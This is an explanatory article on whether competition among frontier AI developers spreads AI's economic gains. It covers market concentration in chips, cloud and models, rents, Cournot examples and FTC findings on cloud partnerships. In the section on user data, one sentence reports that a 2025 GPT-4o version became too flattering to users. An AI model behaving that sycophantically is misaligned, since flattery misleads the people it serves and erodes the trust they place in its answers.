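# Competing AI developers and economic inequality: does having several firms spread the gains?

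## What do inequality and competition mean here, and how are they linked?

Economic inequality is the uneven spread of income, wealth or consumption across a population. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects inequality because software that does people's work shifts income from workers to its owners. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are frontier developers, meaning they train models at or near the highest current level of capability. They compete hard for customers, and economists disagree about whether this competition spreads the gains from AI widely or leaves them with a small group of owners and specialists.

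The debate about incomes goes back to Korinek and Stiglitz's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), which named two ways new technology raises inequality: innovators earn a surplus, and their inventions change wages and the returns to capital. The debate about market structure is more recent. The first draft of Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), from September 2023, described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had a large lead. By September 2024, they counted 14 companies with models that beat the original GPT-4 and called the competition fierce, though they still thought the rising cost of training pushed the market toward fewer firms. *AI monopolies*, a summary in the journal *Economic Policy* of the version they presented in April 2024, connected the two debates. It warned that one or two providers might come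 to control a significant part of the economy, possibly resulting in "stark inequality", but left open what would happen with five or ten providers.

### Income, wealth and consumption

Income is what a person receives over a year from work, property and government. Wealth is the value of what the person owns, minus debts. Consumption is what the person buys and uses. The level of inequality in a country can depend on which of these is measured. Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands, for example, have fairly even incomes but very uneven wealth.

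AI can change income, wealth and consumption separately. If a developer doubles the quality of a free chatbot, its users consume something better, but nobody's money income changes. If the developer's shares double in value, its shareholders are immediately wealthier, even if their income stays flat until the company pays a dividend or they sell.

Economists often summarize how unequal a distribution is with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, puts the Gini coefficient at 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. For shares in listed companies it is well over 0.9. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Another common measure is the percentage of all income that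 goes to the top 1% or 10%, which is easier to picture but doesn't show how the rest is distributed.

### Wages, capital returns and rents

National income splits into a labor share, paid for work, and a capital share, paid to the owners of productive assets such as machines, buildings and software. In developed countries, the capital share has ranged from 20% to 40%, according to Trammell.

The capital share consists of a normal return and rent, which matter differently for competition. The normal return is the amount investors require to keep their money in a business. Rent, in economics, is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. The standard example is profit that rivals have not yet competed away. Korinek and Stiglitz define innovator rents as payoffs above the cost of innovating. Such rents arise when something restricts entry, such as when only a few people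 have the necessary skills. If many equally able innovators can enter, the rent each can expect falls to zero.

An industry that anyone can enter, and where firms earn no rent on average, can still produce billionaires because the payoffs to innovation are a lottery. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that a few entrepreneurs earn gigantic sums while most earn little. Some rent also goes to employees rather than shareholders. Korinek and Vipra note that engineers who can build frontier models are scarce and take years to train, which has pushed their salaries to extraordinary levels.

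A markup is the price of a product divided by the cost of supplying one more unit. A high markup doesn't always mean a high rent, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to train a model, including a normal return to its investors. This cost is fixed, meaning it stays the same however much the developer sells. Each unit of use then costs $1 to supply, and the developer sells a billion units at $2. The markup is 2, but the rent is zero because the $2 billion in revenue just covers the running costs and the training. At $2.50 and the same sales, the rent would be $500 million. If the price equalled the $1 cost of one more unit, revenue would cover none of the training cost.

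### The layers of the industry

Rents can arise at several stages of AI production. Companies such as Nvidia design specialized chips. Cloud providers put them in data centers and sell compute, the computing capacity that developers need to train and run AI models. Developers use compute and data to build models, and application companies turn the models into products for consumers and businesses. Google, which owns data centers, models and applications, is vertically integrated, meaning that it controls several of these stages. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, finds falling prices and repeated changes of leadership among model developers but strong concentration in chips and cloud services, so any count of competitors has to specify the stage it covers.

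### From the number of firms to a person's income

Leaving taxes and government transfers aside, a simple identity connects market structure to inequality:

*a person's income = that person's wages + that person's ownership share × (normal capital returns + rents)*

Larger rents, a larger capital share, and more concentrated ownership can each raise the incomes of a small group of owners. The number of competing firms directly affects only the rents. It also affects wages indirectly, because competition changes the price of AI and how fast it spreads.

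Trammell uses carrots to illustrate why the size of an industry's income matters for inequality. Two private firms grow 60% to 80% of America's carrots, but this adds almost nothing to income inequality because carrots account for so little of national income. Concentrated ownership of AI would have just as little effect if AI earned as little as carrots do.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a finer version of the accounting, with separate terms for human cognitive work, physical capital and AI services. They expect cognitive work to be the most evenly distributed of the three, because everyone has exactly one brain, and AI services the least. Capital falls in between, since people can accumulate it without limit and leave it to their children. The paper's measure of income inequality rises with each source's share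 of total income and with the inequality within each source. It also rises when the same people do well from several sources. Growiec and colleagues think this is likely, because highly skilled people tend to own more capital. They deliberately leave monopoly power unspecified, so their framework cannot be used to determine what a second or third developer would change. That would require a separate term for rents.

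In an invented economy of 100 people, everyone earns the same wage. Ten people own 90% of the capital, in equal stakes, and the other ninety own the remaining 10%. Total income is 100, of which 60 is wages, 30 is normal capital returns and 10 is rents. The top ten receive a tenth of the wages (6) and nine-tenths of the capital returns and rents (36), for a total of 42.

If competition eliminates the rents and buyers get the whole 10 back through lower prices, with the added purchasing power distributed like wages, the top ten receive 7 from wages and lower prices and 27 from capital, or 34 in total. If automation then moves income from work to capital, so that wages are 20 and capital returns are 80, the top ten receive 2 from wages and 72 from capital, or 74 in total, even though there are still no rents.

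| Case | Wages, or purchasing power shared like wages | Normal capital returns | Rents | Received by the top ten | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers earn rents | 60 | 30 | 10 | 42 | 0.32 |
| Rivalry removes the rents | 70 | 30 | 0 | 34 | 0.24 |
| Automation then moves income to capital | 20 | 80 | 0 | 74 | 0.64 |

Each unit of income that moves from owners to wages lowers the top ten's income by 0.8, because they lose 0.9 and get 0.1 back. With rents of 10, perfect competition can lower their income by at most 8, whereas automation in this example raises it by 40. Competition would matter far more if rents were 40 of the 100 units. Spreading ownership would also reduce the top ten's income. With capital returns at 80, it would return to 42 if their stake fell from 90% to 50%.

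The drop to 34 depends on a generous assumption about who benefits from low prices. Korinek and Stiglitz agree that antitrust policy can lower rents and consumer prices, but note that price cuts disproportionately benefit people who have money to spend. If people receive the 10 units in proportion to their other income, the top ten end up with about 37. If a chip supplier with the same ten owners raises its prices and collects the 10 units instead, those owners still receive 42, however many developers compete.

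These figures are all shares of a fixed total, but AI may well enlarge the total, so inequality and living standards can rise together. The bottom ninety receive 66 in the second case and 26 in the third, so they would still be better off in the third if automation made the whole economy more than about two and a half times as large.

The example also holds wages equal, which hides the indirect effect. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy with substitutable workers, whose tasks AI can take over, and complementary workers, who are needed to build AI. The pay of substitutable workers follows the price of the AI that competes with them. A monopolist charges more for AI, which slows its spread, so substitutable workers lose less, complementary workers gain less, and total output is smaller. In their model, competition therefore removes the monopolist's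 rent but widens the gap between wages. The accounting alone does not determine which effect is larger in the overall distribution.

### Two opposed intuitions

Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, made the hopeful case for competition in a New York Times essay of February 2026. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026) quotes its central passage, which argues that users can switch so easily between AI products that companies have had to pass the gains from innovation on to them. OpenAI's subscription has stayed at $20 a month for three years while the product has improved substantially. Furman also cites an estimate that the price of performance equal to GPT-4's fell from $20 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers bill) in late 2022 to $0.40.

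Historical evidence offers some support. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the benefit of new technology between 1948 and 2001, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research. He estimated that innovators captured 7% of the gain at first, and that imitation, expiring patents and better products then reduced their extra profits by about 20% a year. The 2.2% is an average over nearly the whole business economy, and Nordhaus thought that producers with strong patents, such as drug companies, may keep a large fraction. The estimate also doesn't show how the other 98% was divided among buyers. Still, it would be a sharp break with the past if AI developers kept most of the gains they create.

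A more pessimistic view is that if few people own capital, several firms may simply divide the gains among the same few owners. In Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* (2025), inequality specialist Branko Milanovic reports that, on average, 77% of households in advanced and middle-income economies have no cash income from capital, or at most $100 per person a year. In the United States the figure is almost 60%. Milanovic argues that when machines replace labor and the capital share grows, inequality rises almost by necessity. This argument applies even if no firm has a monopoly. Others doubt that competition will last. When the financial columnist Robert Armstrong suggested that consumers might capture much of AI's value, Galloway (2025) answered "No" in *A New AI World*, arguing that a small number of chief executives use cheap capital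 to overwhelm their competitors.

In a podcast quoted in Aussienomics' *The most important conversation in economics we risk getting wrong*, the economist Justin Wolfers makes both a hopeful and a gloomy case about who gains from AI. If AI companies compete until price equals the cost of supplying one more unit, they do not get rich, and the gain goes to either the worker or the boss, depending on policy. If one company wins the market, it can charge an employer $499 a week for software that replaces a worker paid $500 a week, and its stockholders take nearly all the gain. If the developers compete but all need Nvidia's chips, Nvidia can raise its prices and take the gain instead.

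The blog Aussienomics argues that this is too simple, because AI costs money to run and so far looks more like a complement to workers than a replacement. It adds that rivals are challenging Nvidia's position, so the bottleneck will keep moving, perhaps to energy and then to data centers, and the rents will move with it. This is a fair reply to the fear that one firm will own everything. It is less reassuring about the households in Milanovic's figures, because rents that pass from a chip designer to a power company still go to people who own capital.

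## How concentrated is the AI industry in 2026?

The AI industry is most concentrated in chipmaking. One company builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, another manufactures most of those chips, and a third, Nvidia, designs the chips that provide about 60% of the world's AI compute. Five American companies own about 70% of the world's AI compute. There is more competition among the four or five frontier developers. By one estimate, open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are about six months behind those developers' best models.

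### How to measure concentration

Regulators often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, while four equal firms score 2,500. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms, so the index rises when customers move to the leader, even if no firm leaves the market. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal firms that would produce it, so a score of 3,000 corresponds to about 3.3 equal firms.

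Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. In such a market, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500. Five equal firms score 2,000, and unequal firms score higher, so any market with five or fewer firms now counts as highly concentrated, however hard they compete. A high score is therefore weak evidence that customers are paying too much. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that antitrust cases mostly depend on direct evidence, such as whether prices rose after a merger.

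### Chips and the machines that make them

Advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier, so this layer scores the maximum of 10,000. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses the machines to make chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, among others. AI chips bring in about a third of TSMC's revenue (Prickett Morgan, 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on TSMC.

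Most figures for chip design come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many AI chips exist and who has them. It measures chips in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, based on how many simple calculations each chip can perform per second at its peak. For example, one million of Google's seventh-generation chips count as 2.3 million H100s. This allows different chips to be compared, though their actual performance depends on the task.

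Nvidia accounted for just over 60% of the computing power of AI chips, and Google and Amazon for most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a January summary of Epoch AI's data. In November, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) still put Nvidia's share at about 60%.

Nvidia's 60% contributes 3,600 points to the HHI. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates their capacity as equal to almost 4 million H100s, or about a fifth of the world's AI compute. That adds 400 points. The score for chip design is therefore at least 4,000, which is more than twice the regulators' threshold and equivalent to a market of about two and a half equal firms.

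Even this may understate Nvidia's position with ordinary buyers. Google has put most of its TPUs in its own data centers, where customers can only rent them. Excluding Google's chips, Nvidia's share would be 75%, which alone contributes over 5,600 points. However, Goldstein and Salib see the TPU as a successful challenge to Nvidia's former near-monopoly. The distinction between in-house chips and chips for sale is also becoming less clear, because Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs in 2026.

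Nvidia shows little sign so far of losing its dominance. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) reports that this dominance is spreading from training to inference, the running of finished models for customers. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-center revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8%, meaning it sold its products for about four times what they cost to produce, excluding research and other overheads. This margin is better evidence of market power than any market share, though part of it pays for designing the next chip.

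Nvidia's top four or five customers provided about half of its data-center revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures cited by Epoch AI. Buyers that large can bargain, and several design their own chips.

The global figures also don't show the separate market in China, where US export controls limit what Nvidia may sell. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million (55%) of the 4 million AI chips delivered there in 2025, and Chinese suppliers shipped 1.65 million (41%), according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Nvidia had claimed a 95% share before the controls. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI chips when measured by computing power instead of units. Export controls have created more competition among suppliers in China, but Chinese companies owned only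 about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

### Cloud computing

Most frontier developers rent their chips, mainly from the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest fleets of data centers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

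Google owns the most AI chips, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the total. According to an article on longform.social, Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft has just under 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. If Google's 5 million are 25% of the total, the other four companies' shares are roughly 17%, 12%, 11% and 5%. The five contribute about 1,240 points to the HHI. If no other owner is larger than Oracle, the rest can add at most about 150 points, so the score is below 1,400. By the regulators' standard, ownership of AI chips is not highly concentrated, even though five companies own most of them.

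A developer looking for chips to rent has fewer choices than this suggests. Meta has no cloud business, and Google keeps part of its fleet for its own models, search and advertising. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud companies and "almost certainly the top three AI clouds as well", according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. It is unclear how much of their compute they rent out, so the share of chips each company holds is only a rough guide to its share of the rental market.

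AI developers often rent computing capacity from their competitors. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialized cloud company. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and from Google, whose Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude. SpaceX, which owns the developer formerly called xAI, now rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. When customers move from Gemini to Claude, Google loses sales but may gain rental income. The number of rival developers therefore overstates how many separate businesses depend on their sales.

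### Frontier models

Sources disagree even on the number of frontier developers. Goldstein and Salib count "three—maybe three and a half": OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds Meta's AI laboratory and estimates how much compute each of the five used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined, on owned or rented chips. The last column of the table converts Epoch AI's central estimates into shares of the five developers' total.

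| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence interval | Share among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

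These shares give an HHI of about 2,200, which is above the regulators' threshold. But the lowest possible HHI for five firms is 2,000, so the result mostly reflects the decision to count five. No developer dominates, and OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is well within the margin of error because outsiders cannot see how much of Google's fleet goes to its AI lab.

The developers' market shares are much smaller if the market includes all AI compute. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI. On this measure, the five would contribute fewer than 560 points to the index. But much of the remaining compute is used for tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see, and systems built for those tasks are no substitute for a frontier model. The narrower measure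 is therefore a better guide to competition for customers, while the wider one matters more to new entrants because it shows that plenty of chips exist outside the leading laboratories.

Ranking developers by the hardware they own instead of what they use would change the order completely. Google would be far ahead, and OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three strongest developers, would almost disappear from the table because they own very little of the hardware they run on.

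In late 2024, Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI had a significant lead in users and revenue, although the best models were similar enough in quality to be close substitutes. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around one billion users in September 2026. Many of them pay nothing, so OpenAI's share of users can differ widely from its share of spending by businesses and consumers, or of the tokens that models process.

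Suppose that one developer has 90 million users who pay $1 a month on average. Its only rival has 10 million users, mostly programmers, who each process 20 times as many tokens and pay $15 a month. The first developer has 90% of the users, but the rival leads with 69% of the tokens and 62.5% of the revenue. The HHI is 8,200 by users, about 5,700 by tokens and about 5,300 by revenue. Revenue is the most useful of these measures for studying inequality because owners are paid out of it, though it doesn't measure costs. User numbers are a better guide to who benefits from free products.

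### Applications

AI applications do not form one market, so a single concentration score for them would mean little. A programming assistant, for example, does not compete with a system that ranks advertisements. Some products, such as chatbots, come mostly from the frontier developers. Google and Meta also build AI into search, advertising and social media, where they were dominant before the current models existed. A market share calculated across all AI applications would therefore combine this older market power with power gained from the current models.

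Independent application companies can choose among model suppliers. The large clouds offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as open-weight models, as Epoch AI notes, so a company can often switch models without switching clouds. This puts pressure on the developers but not on the cloud company, which is paid for the computing either way.

### How often the lead changes

A market with few firms can still be competitive if the leader has to keep improving to stay ahead. GPT-4 had a large lead in 2023, but in November 2024 Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories with better models.

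Their ranking comes from a public leaderboard, then run by a group called LMSYS, on which users see two answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The votes produce scores like those of chess players. If one model's score exceeds another's by Δ points, its chance of winning a vote is

*P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))*

In November 2024 OpenAI's best model had 1,340 points, Google DeepMind's 1,303, xAI's 1,290 and Anthropic's 1,286. At those scores, users would prefer OpenAI's answer to Google DeepMind's 55% of the time and to Anthropic's 58% of the time. They would prefer it to an answer from the original GPT-4, which had 1,186 points, about 71% of the time. OpenAI's best model was thus much further ahead of GPT-4, released less than two years earlier, than of its three closest rivals.

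First place changed hands several times in 2024. Anthropic held it briefly in March, and Google DeepMind took it in early August, but OpenAI then regained it with an update. All four leading laboratories had released or updated their top model within the previous three months. xAI had reached the top three only 17 months after its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

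The lead kept changing hands in 2025. xAI's Grok 3 led the same leaderboard in February, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, OpenAI's GPT-5 in August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and which of them is best depends on the test.

The lead changes every few months among a nearly constant group of companies. The four laboratories at the top in November 2024 are the same ones that Goldstein and Salib list in 2026, though xAI's place among them is now doubtful. Buyers benefit from the turnover, since each new leader gives them a reason to switch. The turnover does less to spread ownership, because the lead passes between the shareholders of the same few companies. Costs and access to chips explain why so few others have joined them.

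Shares of compute can also change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The company has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total AI compute has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, so a developer that only doubled its capacity each year would lose share. The shares in the table are a year old and may already be wrong.

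### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models give customers options beyond the frontier developers. If the license allows it, any cloud company can run one without paying the developer for each use, so several suppliers can compete to offer the same model. Goldstein and Salib argue that counting frontier firms therefore exaggerates concentration. They write that developers such as DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team consistently offer models that would have been at the frontier six months earlier, and train them for a fraction of the cost.

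The paper's example is DeepSeek's v3, which was as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o but came later and cost far less to train. Its six-month figure comes from a November 2024 Time magazine article, so the gap may have changed since.

A six-month gap matters more to some buyers than to others. A company that uses AI to sort invoices can save money by using an older model. A bank defending itself against attackers who have the newest tools may pay a great deal for the best one. Open-weight models therefore limit prices for ordinary work far more than prices for the hardest tasks.

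This gap is between public models, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. Open-weight developers also test their models before release, so the true gap is larger than the public one only if the closed laboratories hold their models back for longer. For example, if the closed laboratories held models back for four months and open-weight developers released theirs immediately, a public gap of six months would be a true gap of ten. Outsiders have no reliable way to measure either delay.

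The public gap is the one that affects today's prices, because nobody can buy an unreleased model. The hidden gap matters for later competition, because a laboratory can use its best model to help build the next one. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training rather than serving customers. Holding models back can also make the market look more competitive than it is. If a leader delays a release by three months, open-weight rivals get closer to the best model on sale, although the leader's technical advantage has not shrunk.

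## Why do so few firms reach the frontier, and will the number last?

Few firms reach the frontier because a developer must spend heavily before it can sell anything, and because chips, experienced researchers and unpublished know-how are all scarce. Whether today's four or five frontier firms last depends mainly on which grows faster, the cost of staying at the frontier or the amount customers pay for frontier models. Recent evidence suggests that developers now spend more of that cost on research than on the final training run.

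### Fixed costs and the number of firms

Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into three parts. Pre-training, which creates the general model, is a large fixed cost, about $130 million in computing for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Adapting the model to a particular use adds a smaller fixed cost. Running the model is cheap by comparison. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $1 per 100,000 tokens of text from GPT-4o, which was probably close to its own cost. Because the training cost is fixed, a developer that doubles its customers halves its training cost per customer.

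There are also economies of scope, meaning one firm can make several products more cheaply than several specialists can. Suppose a general model costs 400 to train and 5 to adapt to each of ten industries, for a total of 450. Ten specialist models at 60 each would cost 600. A specialist must earn back 60 in its one industry, while a developer that has already recovered its 400 elsewhere needs to earn only 5 there.

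A standard model of competition, named after the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, shows how fixed costs limit the number of firms. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given. Suppose the price is *P* = 100 − *Q*, where *Q* is the total quantity sold, and each unit costs 20 to supply. A firm that sells *q* while its rivals sell *R* earns (80 − *R* − *q*) × *q*, which is largest when *q* = (80 − *R*)/2. If there are *n* identical firms, then *R* = (*n* − 1)*q*, and so

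*q* = 80 / (*n* + 1)

The gap between price and unit cost is also 80/(*n* + 1), so each firm's profit before fixed costs is the square of that number. Buyers' surplus, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay, is *Q*²/2.

| Firms | Price | Profit per firm, before fixed costs | Profit of all firms, before fixed costs | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 800 |
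| 3 | 40 | 400 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 178 | 889 | 2,222 |
| 7 | 30 | 100 | 700 | 2,450 |

Buyers gain the most from the first rivals. Going from one firm to three gives them another 1,000, while going from three to five adds only 422.

If training a model costs 100, seven firms can just cover it. An eighth would reduce each firm's profit before that cost to 79, so it stays out. If training costs 400, only three firms can cover it. Quadrupling the training cost raises the price from 30 to 40 and leaves buyers 650 worse off, even though no firms have merged or colluded.

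A larger market supports more firms. With *S* times as many buyers and a fixed cost of *F*, the number of firms is 80√(*S*/*F*) − 1, rounded down. If training costs quadruple, seven firms survive if the market also quadruples, but four survive if it only doubles.

Having more firms also means more duplicated spending. At a training cost of 100 each, seven firms spend 700 in total and have no profit left, so the total gain is the 2,450 that goes to buyers. Three firms would spend only 300. Their owners would keep 900 and buyers would gain 1,800, for a total of 2,700. That total is larger, but a third of it goes to owners, so someone who cares about inequality could reasonably prefer seven firms.

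The example assumes fairly gentle competition. If two firms sold identical products and competed only on price, they would undercut each other until the price reached 20, and neither would recover its training cost. Fierce price competition can therefore reduce the number of firms the market can support. Korinek and Vipra thought pricing in late 2024 was close to this extreme. Developers can avoid it by offering different products. Goldstein and Salib note that some users find Claude's personality less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and that one model may be better at code and another at mathematics, so customers may keep paying for both.

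### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. In symbols, *C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂), where *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing quantity *Q*.

Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs are reducing the number of frontier developers that a market of a given size can support. When they wrote, the computing power used to train frontier models had grown about fourfold a year for 15 years, and spending on it about threefold. They compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s, when many firms lost money for years in the hope of outlasting their rivals, and the few that survived earned monopoly rents. They suspect that rising costs help explain why three smaller developers, Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, gave up much of their independence in 2024. But they also expect the market to grow as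 models improve, and they don't claim to know whether costs or profits will rise faster.

Goldstein and Salib argue that training costs look large only because people compare them with the wrong thing. They estimate the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and of serving ChatGPT's users at around $5 billion, compared with more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025. On those figures, training is not a major obstacle to entry. However, OpenAI and its rivals were losing money, which Goldstein and Salib attribute mostly to spending on research, development and growth. A developer that stopped doing research would soon fall behind, so a firm deciding whether to enter has to count research as a fixed cost, just like training.

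If fixed costs include research, it is much less clear that the market is growing as fast as they are. By March 2026, OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $25 billion, nearly double the 2025 figure, but its planned spending on compute had roughly tripled. If fixed costs tripled and the market doubled in the Cournot example, the number of firms would fall from seven to five. This comparison is rough because much of OpenAI's compute serves customers and revenue may have grown faster later in the year.

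Goldstein and Salib's better argument is about firms just behind the frontier. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $500 million in eight months and $125 million in two years. They compare this to a nineteenth-century railroad whose rivals' cost of laying track halved every eight months. Returns to compute also diminish steeply. If a model's error rate is proportional to compute^−0.05, for example, a rival with a tenth of the compute has an error rate only 12% higher.

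DeepSeek's V3 reportedly cost a little over $5 million to train, compared with more than $100 million for the weaker GPT-4. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made the cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now build a similar model for about $5 million because DeepSeek has published its methods. Their reply is convincing for firms that want to copy V3, but it is little help in estimating the cost of catching up with developers that publish less.

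Goldstein and Salib also argue that some market power is useful because it pays for innovation. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, studied how the prospect of temporary monopoly profits encourages firms to innovate. Patents rely on the same incentive. In Goldstein and Salib's account, a frontier developer earns high profits for a few months until followers compete them away, and then it has to innovate again.

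Whether a firm recovers the cost of developing a frontier model depends on how long its lead lasts. Suppose a new model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $200 million a month above its running costs until followers match it. A six-month lead would bring in $1.2 billion, enough to cover the development cost, but a four-month lead would bring in only $800 million. Cheap imitation therefore protects buyers but also makes frontier models harder to finance. It could reduce the number of firms at the frontier even as the number just behind it grows.

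The two papers therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Goldstein and Salib give good reasons to expect many suppliers of slightly older models, but weaker reasons to expect many firms at the frontier. They think today's four or so frontier firms might be close to the best number for innovation.

### Does user data protect the leaders?

In search and social media, popular products collect more data, which improves them and attracts still more users. Something similar could happen with AI in three separate markets, according to *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, a summary of the economist Joshua Gans's research that he had Claude write. These are the markets for training data, from which a model learns; input data, which it needs for a particular task; and the predictions it produces. An entrant may do well in one of these markets and be shut out of another.

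Established firms have some advantage in training data. Developers have used most of the high-quality public text on the internet, and Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites block OpenAI's data-collecting software. Google can train on YouTube videos and xAI on posts from X. A newcomer can pay for data or generate it with another model, but generating it requires more compute.

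Data from a product's own users is less of a barrier. Korinek and Vipra point to Gans's result that a lagging firm can benefit more than the leader from extra user data if the returns diminish quickly enough. Suppose quality equals the square root of the amount of data. A leader with 100 units has a quality of 10, and a follower with 25 has 5. If each collects another 25 units, the leader's quality rises by 1.2 and the follower's by 2.1. But the follower still has to attract the users who supply those 25 units, and people tend to stay with the product they know.

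Goldstein and Salib go further and argue that user data has become almost irrelevant. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning. They give a model problems with checkable answers, let it make many attempts, and adjust it to make the reasoning that succeeded more likely. Progress depends on engineers who can design good problems and virtual environments, and on the compute to run the attempts. Too much training on users' reactions can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became too flattering. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data could matter again for jobs such as an electrician's, which a model might have to learn by watching people at work.

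Input data may give established firms a more lasting advantage. An assistant that manages someone's appointments needs access to their email and calendar, which Google or Microsoft may already hold. Both companies have built AI into their office software. Gans observes that a firm with a weaker model can keep its customers if the model comes inside a platform they already use. A startup could therefore reach the frontier and still struggle to sell its model.

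### Contracts with cloud companies

Developers that don't own data centers need a cloud company willing to supply computing power on a huge scale. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about three such relationships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports its staff's findings from documents dated before October 2024.

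The cloud companies took equity stakes in the developers and also got them to commit to buying cloud services. Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google, so much of the invested money would return to the investor as revenue. One cloud company noted that it could use the data centers itself or rent them out if its partner ran out of money. A cloud company can therefore back a frontier developer with less risk than an ordinary investor, which puts developers without such a backer at a disadvantage.

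Some contracts also made it hard for developers to leave their cloud partners. OpenAI had agreed to use Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider, and Microsoft had built a supercomputer specifically for training OpenAI's models. At least one developer's contract barred it from releasing a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, and from keeping a substantially better version for its own customers.

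The FTC staff worried that cloud companies might favor their partners when chips are scarce. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of its AI chips. Another document, from 2023, described a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods but that the company could not serve. These documents are evidence of a shortage, but not of any intent to exclude rivals. The staff did not assess whether the partnerships broke the law or harmed competition. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak supported publishing the findings but dissented from the section on their possible implications.

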